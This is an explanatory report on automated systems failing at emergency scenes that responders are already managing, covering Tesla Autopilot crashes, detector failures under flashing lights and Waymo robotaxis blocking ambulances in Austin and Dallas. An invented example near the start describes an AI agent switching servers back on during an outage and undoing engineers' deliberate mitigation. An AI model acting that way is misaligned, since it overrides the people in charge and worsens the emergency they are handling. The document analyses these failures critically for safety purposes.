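# AI failures in emergencies that people are already handling

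## What counts as an emergency that people are already handling?

Automated systems now drive cars, carry paying passengers and repair other software. They sometimes encounter an emergency that people are already handling, such as a crash that a fire crew has closed off or an online service that engineers are restoring after an outage. The people handling the emergency are called responders, and they include firefighters, police officers, paramedics and on-call engineers. An automated system that fails while responders are working can give them a second problem to deal with.

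In one invented case, a car is travelling along a motorway at night, with its driver-assistance system steering and braking while the driver supervises. Ahead, a fire crew has parked its truck across the right-hand lane to shield the people working on a wreck behind it. There are flashing lights and a line of flares, and a firefighter is waving traffic left over a solid line. An attentive driver understands the scene at once and moves over. The system's inputs are lane markings that run straight on, a large stationary object at an odd angle, and a person standing in the road.

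In the other case, an online shop's payment service is failing. An engineer has found that a faulty release is corrupting records, and she has switched off half the servers to limit the damage while colleagues prepare a repair. Someone on another team notices that payments are slow and asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, to fix the service. The agent finds half the servers off and traffic piling up on the rest, so it switches the servers back on.

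In these failures, someone handling an emergency has changed the situation on purpose, but the AI system acts as though nobody had. It might stay in its lane or restart a stopped server, which would be right on most days. Both cases have real counterparts, in Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles and in the work of AI agents during outages of computing services or power supplies.

### The three features of a managed scene

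A managed scene is a place or computer system whose normal state has broken down and where people are already directing the response. Their temporary instructions replace the usual rules.

Even a small disruption can count as an emergency. Caltrans' *Control of Traffic Through Traffic Incident Management Areas* (2026), a chapter of California's manual on traffic signs and controls, defines a traffic incident as any unplanned event that impedes the normal flow of traffic, from a stalled car to a flood. The threshold in computing is about as low. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large services, advises engineers to declare an incident if they need a second team, if customers can see the outage, or if an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved the problem.

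Taking charge means much the same thing in emergency services and at Google, because both draw on the Incident Command System, in which one commander keeps track of the overall situation and assigns defined roles. American emergency services use this system, and Caltrans notes that national rules require it at traffic incidents. Under Google's version, only the operations team should change the system during an incident. Google explains why with a fictional engineer, Malcolm, who is certain that one small change will help. He deploys it without telling the colleague in charge, and the last working servers restart and fail. Google calls this "freelancing", and the term fits the agent in the payment example fairly closely.

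The same guidance assigns someone to track how the system has diverged from its normal state, so that engineers can restore it afterwards. What looks abnormal at a managed scene is therefore partly damage and partly the responders' own work. A fire engine parked across a lane obstructs traffic but also serves as a barrier. A server that is off may have crashed, or an engineer may have turned it off. Damage and deliberate changes can look identical from outside, and an AI system that cannot tell them apart will sometimes undo the responders' work as if it were damage.

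On roads, the third feature has the force of law. Article 6 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the Vienna treaty on which many countries base their traffic codes, ranks the instructions of officials directing traffic above signs, signals, road markings and traffic regulations. American state law has similar provisions. For example, a statute of the Pennsylvania General Assembly requires drivers to obey traffic-control devices unless a uniformed officer or another suitably dressed and authorised person directs otherwise. Governments are extending the duty to driverless vehicles. Britain's guidance for first responders, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), requires vehicles in the pilot to follow directions from authorised people, including workers directing traffic at roadworks. Draft United Nations guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, would require automated driving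 systems to have strategies for detecting and responding to such instructions, though a manufacturer could meet this requirement by using remote staff or letting the official drive the vehicle.

The legal rule is harder to obey than it sounds. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails*, a survey of driverless vehicles' stopping behaviour, that human drivers work out who is in charge from uniforms, gestures, barricades, flashing lights and eye contact. According to Caltrans, emergency lights provide only a warning and no effective traffic control, so a driver who sees them knows that something has happened but not where to go. At a minor incident there may be no cones, because setting up a lane closure is often impractical for a blockage of under half an hour.

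It is harder for an AI agent to tell that someone is in charge of a software incident than of an emergency on the road. The Vienna convention requires officials directing traffic to be easily identifiable at a distance, by day and night. An incident commander in a software company wears no uniform, and the instructions may exist only in a chat channel and a shared document. An agent without access to either cannot tell that anyone is in charge. The problem should be easier to fix in software, because a company can connect its agents to the incident record, while no one can do the equivalent for every street.

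### What falls outside the definition

An emergency that nobody has reached yet has the first feature but not the other two. The first car to reach a crash has no one to defer to, and the useful things it can do (stop short, warn others, call for help) depend on its own initiative. An agent that detects a failing disk at four in the morning, while every engineer is asleep, is in a similar position. Once responders arrive, the same initiative can interfere with their work. A system therefore has to detect both the emergency and whether people have taken charge of it, and the right action may reverse from one minute to the next.

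Ordinary rare events, such as a mattress on the motorway or a horse in the road, differ from managed scenes. They may be hard for a driving system to handle, but the traffic rules still hold and nobody is issuing new ones. Managed scenes are also not especially rare. In a July 2026 letter to developers of driverless vehicles, NHTSA (2026), the American road-safety regulator, wrote that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" A single motorist may pass only a few in a year, but a large fleet working a city day and night will keep meeting them, and a developer can plan for them in a way that isn't possible for events like a horse in the road.

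Some cases are hard to classify. Roadworks have people in charge and temporary rules but no emergency, so they are a useful comparison but don't count as managed scenes. A citywide blackout is harder to place. The city as a whole qualifies because the city and the power company are directing a response, but most dark junctions have no officer, and drivers there follow the ordinary rule for dead signals. The physical boundary of a scene is sometimes explicit. Caltrans, for example, measures an incident area from the first warning device to the last, or to the point where traffic is back in its lane and clear of the incident. In many cases, though, the only boundary is the one the responders have in mind.

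### Four ways to do harm

A system *enters* a managed scene when it goes into an area responders have closed off, or starts changing equipment they have reserved for themselves. On a road, the danger is physical. In an outage, even an otherwise harmless command can make the problem harder to diagnose, because engineers checking the effect of their last change can no longer be sure that change caused what they see.

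An AI system *obstructs* the scene when it takes up room or resources that responders need. The standard example is a driverless car that stops in front of an ambulance. An agent could similarly flood an overloaded database with diagnostic queries, or hold a lock that keeps engineers from deploying their fix.

An AI system *undoes* the response when it reverses something responders did deliberately, as the payment agent did. This harm comes mostly from software. A car can flatten a hose or scatter cones, but it has few other ways to reverse a firefighter's work. Much operations software is built to keep a system at its normal settings, so it corrects deliberate changes to those settings as if they were faults.

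Finally, it can give responders *wrong information*. An agent may blame the wrong component and delay engineers by half an hour, or a taxi company's staff may tell a police officer that a car cannot move when it can. This harm deserves more attention than it gets, because it can happen even under the most obvious precaution, letting the system advise but never act. The developers surveyed in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted AI to help them work out which services an incident had affected and which recent changes might explain it, but they did not want it to repair live systems without human oversight. *ActionNex* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system of the same name that is close to this arrangement. It follows the signals and conversations of a cloud outage and recommends next steps, which people then carry out. Such a system has little opportunity to enter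 the scene or undo anything, but it can still be wrong when nobody has much time to check.

Reducing one of the four harms sometimes increases another. A car that stops at the first sign of trouble will seldom enter an emergency scene but will often obstruct one. Tandon and colleagues trace this to an assumption in the usual safety design that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle, but an ambulance crew in a narrow street may not be able to adapt. The industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2024) classifies interactions between responders and driverless vehicles as direct, indirect or informational. This classification includes interactions that go well, so it cannot replace a list of harms.

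### The basic terms

*Driver assistance* leaves a person responsible. According to the standards body SAE International's chart of automation levels, reproduced in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), people using these features are driving even with their feet off the pedals and must supervise constantly. The car in the first example has driver assistance. In *driverless operation*, nobody has that duty. According to the *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, British law treats a vehicle as driving itself when an individual is not controlling it and does not need to monitor it. A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries passengers with no human driver aboard.

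Driverless vehicles still get help from people through *remote assistance*, which AVSC (2023) defines as guidance from a distance without direct control of the vehicle. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that when a Waymo robotaxi cannot determine how to proceed, it contacts a remote team, someone there indicates the safest action, and the car does the driving. California DMV's rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, who steer and brake from a distance.

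A *fallback* is what a system does when it cannot continue normally. A driver assistance system falls back on the driver. A driverless car usually enters a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV text describes as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. An AI agent might halt and ask a person, which is safe only if it has not left a change half finished. An *override* is a means for a responder to stop, move or redirect the system, such as a switch that lets a firefighter put a robotaxi into manual mode and roll it out of the way.

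The term *AI agent* has several definitions. OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* describes systems with some autonomy that pursue goals and can perceive and act in physical or virtual environments. This would include a robotaxi. A narrower definition, software that changes live systems to carry out a task, is more convenient when cars and computing need to be kept separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that because agents act directly, their failures can do harm before anyone has a chance to intervene.

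*Failover*, which is older and simpler than any AI agent, automatically switches traffic away from equipment judged to be faulty. When one data centre stops responding to health checks, the software sends its users to another. The result depends on whether that judgement is correct and whether the other data centre has enough spare capacity.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. For example, a driving system may have been trained on many examples of traffic in which red means stop, and then encounter an officer waving cars through a red light. Tandon and colleagues note that training data represent rare scenes poorly. The system may have been trained on scenes with officers and scenes with traffic lights, but not on scenes where an officer overrides a light.

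*Correlated failure* means that several systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each of a hundred cars has a one per cent chance of stalling on a given day. If the chances are independent, about one car stalls on a typical day, and ten almost never stall on the same day. If all the cars depend on the same phone network and stall only when it fails, all hundred stall on about one day in a hundred and none stall on the other days. The average is one car a day in both cases. AI agents could share a base model, the trained network on which developers build many different products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises shared models and shared tools as a reliability concern, but notes that evidence of failures among groups of agents in real deployments remains limited.

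### What the evidence has to answer

To find out whether AI systems fail more often in emergencies that people are already handling, we need the conditional failure rate, meaning how often a system fails among encounters of one kind. This rate cannot be calculated from a list of incidents alone, however long, because it also requires a count of the fire scenes that cars passed without trouble. The answer also depends on the comparison, since a robotaxi might do worse at fire scenes than on ordinary streets and still do better than human drivers at the same fire scenes.

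A failure at a managed scene may do more harm than the same failure elsewhere. A car that blocks a lane for three minutes on a quiet afternoon is a nuisance, but if it blocks an ambulance for that long, someone may die. Expected harm is the number of encounters times the failure rate per encounter times the average harm of a failure. If that average is much higher at managed scenes, they would deserve special attention even where the failure rate is no higher than elsewhere.

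Emergencies differ in whether one AI system fails or many fail at once. Firefighters can push one stalled self-driving car aside, but not cars at forty junctions, so total harm may grow faster than the number of failures, and an average per vehicle will understate it. The fix would also differ. Better recognition of flares and hand signals helps a car that misreads a scene, but not a fleet that has stopped because every car is waiting for an answer from the same remote team.

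## Why did driver-assistance systems hit parked emergency vehicles?

On 22 January 2018, a Tesla drove into a fire engine in Culver City, near Los Angeles. The fire engine was parked partly in the travel lanes with its lights flashing while its crew dealt with an earlier crash. The Tesla was running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers to keep the car in its lane and uses adaptive cruise control to hold a set speed and slow behind slower traffic. Krisher (2021), in *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles*, reported that this was the earliest of 11 crashes that led NHTSA to open an investigation in August 2021. The investigation covered 765,000 cars, almost everything Tesla had sold in the United States since the 2014 model year.

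In each of these crashes, an automated system drove into a scene that people were already managing, and the driver who was supposed to stop it did not. Investigators have a much better explanation for why the drivers didn't step in than for why the cars didn't slow down.

### The sixteen crashes

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) explains how the agency chose the crashes it examined. NHTSA published it in June, when it upgraded the case to a fuller engineering analysis. Investigators began with 11 crashes and dropped one, in Laguna Beach, because the vehicle that the Tesla hit was parked out of traffic with no lights on. They then added six: three that happened after the investigation opened, one from 2020 that the agency learned of only in March 2022, and two that Tesla disclosed in answer to a letter. The resulting 16 crashes involved 15 injuries and one death.

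This selection is useful for finding common features but, like any list of incidents, cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. People driving without automation hit responders' vehicles too. The set also includes road maintenance vehicles, such as a truck carrying a crash cushion to protect road workers, so a few of the cases may have involved roadworks rather than emergencies.

All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, where Tesla's manual recommended using Autopilot, so use on the wrong roads can't explain them. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact, enough time for a car at 70 mph to cover about 250 metres. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact. The cars' separate collision warnings came on in most cases, but only just before the crash, and automatic emergency braking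 activated in about half.

In the eleven cars with detailed logs, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash, yet every car registered the driver's hands on the wheel. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the crash, and four gave none at all during that final stretch of Autopilot use. Most of these drivers were therefore supervising properly by the system's own test, but that test detected hands on the wheel, and a driver can keep both hands there while looking at something else.

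### What NHTSA concluded about the drivers

Teslas using Autopilot also hit obstacles other than fire engines. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. After the agency excluded those with too little data, another driver at fault or no Autopilot involvement, the largest group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla struck something in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. They include the crashes into emergency vehicles and a fatal one in Warrenton, Virginia, in which a Tesla hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path.

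Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it had been visible for more than ten, and for under two seconds in only eight. They could tell how the driver responded in 135 crashes, and in 82 per cent of those the driver either never braked or braked in the last second.

NHTSA put much of the responsibility on Autopilot's design, not just on the drivers. Its engineers found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and then switched its own steering off, while other companies' systems paused and resumed, which let the driver take part. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation that April, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what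 drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It considered the resulting misuse foreseeable, and had already argued in 2022 that foreseeable misuse can be evidence of a defect.

This evidence doesn't show how often cars using Autopilot crash, because Tesla gets automatic reports mainly of crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires. NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported by police. The agency relied instead on what happened in each crash, especially how long the hazard had been in view.

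### The recall and what followed

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 through a software update. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, the remedy had five parts. Tesla made its attention alerts larger and moved them up the screen on two models. It tightened the monitoring of drivers just after they switched Autopilot on, and as they approached traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Owners could also choose a simpler way to switch the system on and off, so that accidentally overriding the steering would not leave cruise control running.

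All five changes concern the driver or the controls, and none alters how the car detects a parked vehicle. Tesla had worked on detection separately. In October 2021, NHTSA had asked the company about an earlier software update meant to improve detection of emergency lights in the dark.

On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a new one into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists among its reasons crashes in cars that already had the update and the results of the agency's own tests. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA reported 20 such crashes, nine of them frontal, and said its test centre could find no difference in when the warnings began between updated and older cars when the camera that watches the driver was covered. Owners of existing cars also had to turn on the simpler control themselves and could turn it off again while driving.

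Twenty crashes among two million cars prove little without the mileage, which NHTSA requested from Tesla among other data. Tesla asked for more time to answer some of the questions, and NHTSA agreed in August 2024 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01*, 2024). As of December 2026, the query appears to be still open, with no published finding. Nearly every car has the update, 2,007,492 out of 2,031,220 according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

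### Why software discounts stationary objects

Inattention explains why nobody corrected the car, but a large truck standing in the lane ought to be easy for the car itself to detect. The clearest account of why it isn't comes from two crashes investigated in detail by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. In both, a Ford using the company's hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary cars at over 70 mph at night in early 2024. The crashes killed three people in total. Neither was a managed scene, since no responders were present, but the detection problem is the same.

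NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that Ford deliberately designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford defines a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors have never registered as moving, which includes a fire engine that parked ten minutes earlier but not a car that brakes to a halt in view of the sensors.

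Ford's reason was false alarms. Radar measures the speed of moving things well, but it also picks up signs, overpasses and bridge supports, which the software can mistake for stopped vehicles. The problem gets worse at long range, where the software has to decide whether to brake if the car is moving fast. Suppose, for illustration, that a car passes 10,000 harmless stationary objects for every vehicle stopped in its lane, and that its software mistakes one in a thousand of those objects for a hazard. The car will brake unnecessarily ten times for every stopped vehicle, and sudden braking on a motorway can itself cause a crash.

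Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and Ford did not give it the same speed limit. But it brakes only when the combined camera and radar data indicate a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. In one crash, in Philadelphia, the camera never detected a threat. The combined system registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, about 15 metres away, probably from radar alone. The software requested a warning in the last fifth of a second and never requested braking.

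Drivers also complain about the opposite error, braking for nothing. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended the investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. But the agency was judging cars that already filter out many false alarms. With a weaker filter, they would brake for nothing more often, and the hazard might no longer be low. Manufacturers may worry too much about false braking and too little about missed vehicles, but the agency's finding doesn't establish that.

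### What flashing lights do to a camera

Responders leave their lights on so that people will see them. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether those lights make a vehicle harder for software to detect.

Camera-based systems rely on an object detector, a program that finds objects in an image and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system ignores anything that scores below a set threshold, such as 0.5. Raising the threshold makes the system react less often to cars that aren't there, but also makes it miss more real cars.

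The researchers mounted emergency lights on an ordinary car and filmed it through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and then 15 seconds with them on. They ran four widely used detectors (YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores rose and fell continually, and YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN sometimes scored the car below 0.4. In the most striking pair of frames from the Tesla's camera, SSD scored the car at 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. The researchers found similar swings when they repeated the test with the cameras of six other driver-assistance systems, one from an unnamed car maker and five sold off the shelf.

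The researchers suggest that the cause is flare, the streaks and haze that appear when bright light scatters inside a lens. Flare from red and blue lights changes the car's colours in the image, so it no longer looks much like the cars the detector was trained on. To check that the lights were responsible, the researchers measured how fast the scores fluctuated and found a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second, the same frequency that a light sensor recorded from the flashing lights.

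The researchers added three standard tracking programs, which follow objects from one frame to the next, to one of the detectors, but none of them made up for the lost detections. The type of light made a large difference. With blue lights, Faster R-CNN still detected the car in 90 per cent of frames at a strict threshold of 0.9, whereas with red and blue lights a fifth of its scores fell below 0.4.

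Darkness also affected the detectors. The team filmed a car from five metres away at 15-minute intervals as it got dark. In daylight, the detectors' confidence stayed high even with the lights flashing. Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence score was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. A score of 0.59 would still pass a threshold of 0.5, so darkness and flashing lights do not always prevent detection.

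Feldman and colleagues also built a remedy called Caracetamol. It first uses a trained network to remove the flare from each frame, then runs a copy of the detector on the cleaned frame. The researchers gave this copy extra training on night-time images to which they had added artificial emergency lights. The original detector still runs on the untouched frame, so that the system doesn't miss anything it would have found before. Caracetamol then merges the two sets of detections.

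On videos of real emergency vehicles, average confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.71 for an older version of YOLO and from 0.63 to 0.81 for Faster R-CNN. The share of detections scoring above 0.5 rose from 51 to 100 per cent for YOLO and from 71 to 95 per cent for Faster R-CNN. SSD improved much less, from an average of 0.49 to 0.56. Removing the flare took about 5 milliseconds per frame, fast enough for most combinations to keep up with live video.

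The two components of the remedy affected the detectors differently. Extra training alone raised Faster R-CNN's confidence in detecting cars from 0.63 to 0.80, and removing the flare added only 0.01. That detector's trouble seems to have been mostly distribution shift. The standard collection of 100,000 driving images that the team used as its raw material lacked night scenes with emergency lights on. Most of YOLO's gain came only when both components were used together. Even then, the share of its detections with confidence above 0.8 fell from 24 to 7 per cent, so a system with a strict threshold might do worse with the remedy than without it. None of these figures shows whether the improved detectors also report more cars that don't exist.

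The largest limitation is that the researchers had no access to Tesla's detector, or to the footage and internal reports from the sixteen crashes. They used a Tesla's camera with software from other developers, and did not test whether any production car would fail to brake. When they told NHTSA their results, the agency replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights. This reply gives the general finding some support but doesn't connect flare to any particular crash.

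### Which explanation fits the crashes?

The evidence best supports driver inattention as the explanation. Inattention explains why there was no reaction during the eight seconds when the scene was visible, and why crashes without emergency vehicles show the same pattern. It is also consistent with drivers having their hands on the wheel, if we accept that the car's check for hands did not measure attention. But it does not explain any of the car's own behaviour, and a better detector would have prevented some of these crashes even with the driver asleep.

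Degraded vision could fill that gap for crashes in the dark. It is the only one of the three explanations that makes emergency vehicles harder to detect than other parked vehicles, and it would explain why Tesla wrote an update specifically for emergency lights in low light. But NHTSA's 2022 account does not give the light conditions for each crash, so it is unclear how many of the sixteen happened in the dark. Flare from emergency lights also does not obviously explain the Virginia tractor-trailer case. Flare affects cameras, not radar, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why the radar in these cars did not detect the parked vehicles.

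A rule that discounts stationary objects would explain why the radar didn't prevent the crashes. It would apply by day and by night, whether or not the parked vehicle had its lights on. It also fits the late warnings and late braking in the sixteen crashes, since the software's confidence tends to rise as the object gets closer. But the documented rule is Ford's. In its accounts of the Tesla case, NHTSA refers to situations outside Autopilot's detection capabilities but doesn't identify the rule or sensor responsible. Tesla probably faced the same trade-off, but this is an inference from the limits of radar, which are common to the industry.

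These factors can also reinforce each other. Ford's emergency braking, for example, activates only when the camera and radar together give high confidence. If flare lowers the confidence of the camera's detection, the radar signal is too unreliable to trigger braking on its own, and the car keeps going. Only the driver can then prevent a crash, but after months of uneventful driving he believes he doesn't need to watch the road. Tesla's footage and the detector's output from the sixteen crashes could show how much each factor contributed, but neither is public.

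Flare has no real counterpart in software operations, but the other two mechanisms probably apply there. A monitoring tool that suppresses alarms that are usually false will also suppress the rare true one. An engineer who approves an AI agent's commands all day may stop reading them, and a record that she clicked "approve" doesn't show that she read the command, just as a sensor that detects hands on a wheel doesn't show that the driver is watching the road.

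### Newer systems

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), still requires a driver to supervise it, and NHTSA has been investigating how it performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million cars. The suspected defect is that FSD fails to detect when its view has deteriorated, and so does not warn the driver properly. The investigation concerns reduced visibility in general rather than emergency lights, but as in the Autopilot crashes, the car's perception gets worse and the driver who is meant to compensate doesn't know it. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The agency is examining an updated version of Tesla's detection of poor visibility, including which cars can use it, and six recent incidents that may be related.

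Supervision has improved since the Autopilot crashes, but less than hoped. BlueCruise uses a camera to follow the driver's eyes, which should be a better test of attention than checking for hands on the wheel. In the other Ford crash, in San Antonio, the system twice warned the driver to look at the road in the last 30 seconds before the crash. But it counted him as distracted only after he had looked away for five unbroken seconds, and a brief glance ahead reset the clock. In the final five seconds he looked at the road for about one second, and his last glance lasted 0.2 seconds. In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead, although she was drunk and was probably holding her phone up between the steering wheel and the road.

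The NTSB has asked Ford to make its system add up short distractions over a longer period and distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. It also concluded that the cars' collision-avoidance systems probably could not have handled either crash, given a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness. A recently issued federal safety standard covers those conditions. The NTSB does not list flashing emergency lights among them, so a car that can brake for an unlit, stationary saloon may still need a separate test with a fire engine with its lights flashing.

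## What do driverless taxis do at fire, police and medical scenes?

In the Tesla and Ford crashes, the car kept going and the person who was supposed to stop it didn't. A robotaxi has nobody aboard responsible for stopping it, and its usual fallback is to stop and contact remote staff. Many complaints from fire, police and ambulance crews are therefore about cars stopped in the wrong place, though some are about cars that drove into an emergency scene.

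A robotaxi may fail to detect an emergency scene, or detect it but misinterpret an officer's gesture. Its software may select a stopping place that blocks responders. Once the car has stopped, help may come too slowly, or remote staff may give it bad advice. Each fault needs a different fix, so it matters which one occurred.

### San Francisco's early records

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission held a conference on how driverless cars were affecting emergency crews. *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) presented San Francisco's evidence on behalf of its fire, police and transport departments. The city had received reports of almost 600 incidents since driverless operations began, and thought this was probably a fraction of the real number. The fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference in 2023. Some cars had blocked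 the route to an emergency or the entrance to a fire station. Others had driven into areas where firefighters were working, or had hit or nearly hit people and equipment.

The city could not say how often cars stopped unexpectedly, because neither Waymo nor Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, disclosed it. The city's records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours. Its officials thought the process for getting help was part of the problem. A driver responds to eye contact and a wave, but dealing with a stopped robotaxi means talking to a remote adviser. An officer directing traffic can't safely leave a junction to do that for a single car. When the city and the companies reviewed a sample of incidents, both companies attributed some of the trouble to mistakes by their remote advisers.

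At the same conference, Waymo emphasised that it had trained 2,500 first responders, including more than 900 in San Francisco's police and fire departments. The city answered that the training did not address the problems its crews were having. Training can help firefighters deal with a stuck car, but it doesn't prevent cars from getting stuck. The city wanted the companies to close off areas around emergencies faster and to improve how their cars perceived caution tape, cones and wires.

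### Austin, 1 March 2026

At 1:58 a.m. on 1 March 2026, someone called 911 about a shooting outside a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 were injured. The fullest timeline of what Waymo's cars did next comes from the Austin Chronicle's report of what officials said at a city council committee meeting on 29 April.

About eight minutes after the call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance on its way to the scene. Waymo confirmed to the news site Axios that the car was going to pick up a passenger nearby. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, a bystander's video shows the car blocking the whole street and inching forward as a police car pulls up behind it. An officer gets out and talks to the company through the car's speaker system. The ambulance found another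 route.

Accounts differ on how the car got out of the way. Axios describes it driving into a parking garage after the officer's conversation. The Texas Tribune reports that the officer drove it there himself within a minute and a half of arriving. The Tribune's version is probably right, since a spokesperson for the county's emergency medical service also said the officer moved the car.

The second blockage came a few minutes later and involved more cars. The fire department had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh Streets. Firefighters reported four or five Waymos queuing at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police officers signaled by hand for the cars to continue south. They kept signaling for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars did not go. The queue cleared only after responders contacted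 Waymo's remote assistance.

The emergency medical service said that it had resolved the situation quickly, "without a significant impact to patient care or overall response operations". City officials repeated in April that the blockage on Nueces had not affected patients. Both statements concern only the first car, which held up one ambulance that had another way through. The queue at Guadalupe held up several ambulances for longer, and the statements don't show whether it harmed patients.

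It is unclear why the first car stopped across the street. It may have failed to detect the ambulance, or it may have detected it and stopped in response. The other cars queued at least partly because they did not act on the hand signals. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the council that officers had seen driverless cars struggle with human traffic control since July 2023, and that the cars obeyed traffic signals more than they obeyed officers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a car that simply put the light above the officer would have left at the first green. The cars' planned routes may have led into the closed street, or each car may have been waiting for an answer from remote staff.

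Austin also expected Waymo to keep its cars away from the area. City staff said that companies are supposed to draw a geofence, an electronic boundary that their cars must stay outside, about 1,000 feet around a major emergency. Roger Patterson, a commander in the medical service, said that the geofence on 1 March came late and was much smaller than that. A large enough geofence, drawn early enough, would have kept approaching cars out without requiring them to interpret gestures, but it would not have helped with cars already inside.

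Waymo did not attend the April meeting. The company said it had already answered questions in private briefings, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. It told the Chronicle in a statement that it had given officials a detailed but confidential account of the event, including lessons learned and planned improvements to its emergency procedures. That account may well explain both blockages, but other cities and robotaxi companies can't learn from it because it is confidential.

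### Dallas, 28 May 2026

On 28 May, a gas explosion destroyed much of an apartment building in the Oak Cliff district of Dallas, killing three people and injuring five. Deputy constable Jonathan Banda was on his way there when he found an empty Waymo sideways across the street. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo self-driving* (2026) describes his body camera footage of what followed.

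Banda repeatedly told the car to go forward. He then reached in and took hold of the steering wheel, and the car began connecting to support. When a remote assistant came on over the speakers, Banda said there was a fire around the corner and the car had to move at once. The assistant asked him to wait and, more than 30 seconds later, said the system seemed to have a problem. Banda offered to move the car himself, but the assistant said he would first have to give his agency and badge number. Banda protested, then got in and drove the car out of the way. Audacy, a broadcaster, reports that Waymo unlocked the car remotely before he drove it. The exchange took about three and a half minutes.

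Waymo said in a statement that the car was making a three-point turn to leave the area, as other cars were doing, and was giving way to passing traffic when Banda approached. It also said that the street stayed clear and that other vehicles passed unimpeded. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* describes the car as partially blocking the route that fire trucks needed. Both accounts could be true if there was room for a car to pass but not a fire engine. Banda said that he could hear sirens and that another engine was coming down the street with hoses the crews needed.

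The three-and-a-half-minute delay probably made little difference to the people inside. Banda told FOX 4 (*Dallas apartment explosion*) that firefighters could not do much until the gas company had found and closed a shutoff valve. A fire crew had also been at the building before the blast, responding to the leak. Banda's comment is the closest thing to an official view of the effect on victims, but he was describing the scene in general, not assessing the delay.

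If Waymo's account is right, the car sensibly began to leave, as responders would want. It then stopped halfway through the turn and did not follow Banda's instructions. But most of the delay came from getting help. A human driver would have seen a uniformed officer and moved, whereas the remote assistant had to deal with a technical fault and then an identity check, presumably meant to keep strangers from driving off in the company's cars.

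### Why stopping can block a rescue

A stationary car is much less likely to hurt anyone than a moving one, so stopping is usually the cautious choice when a car's software has trouble interpreting its surroundings. Near an emergency, though, even a short delay can do harm. San Francisco's officials told the commission that a fire can double in size in one minute. On that rule of thumb, a three-minute delay could leave the crew facing a fire eight times as large. Responders also tend to have less room to go around a stopped car, because their vehicles are large and take up much of the street. Cars will also tend to stop close to the emergency, because that is where the features that are hard for software to interpret, such as people in the road and vehicles at odd angles, are most common.

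Human drivers usually pull over before stopping for an ambulance. A robotaxi needs to work out where it can stop and still leave a path, and sometimes it has to keep moving until it gets there. Leaving the scene can also obstruct the road for a while, as the three-point turn in Dallas did. A car partway through a turn takes up more of the street than one parked at the kerb, so finishing the turn may be better than giving way to everyone who comes past.

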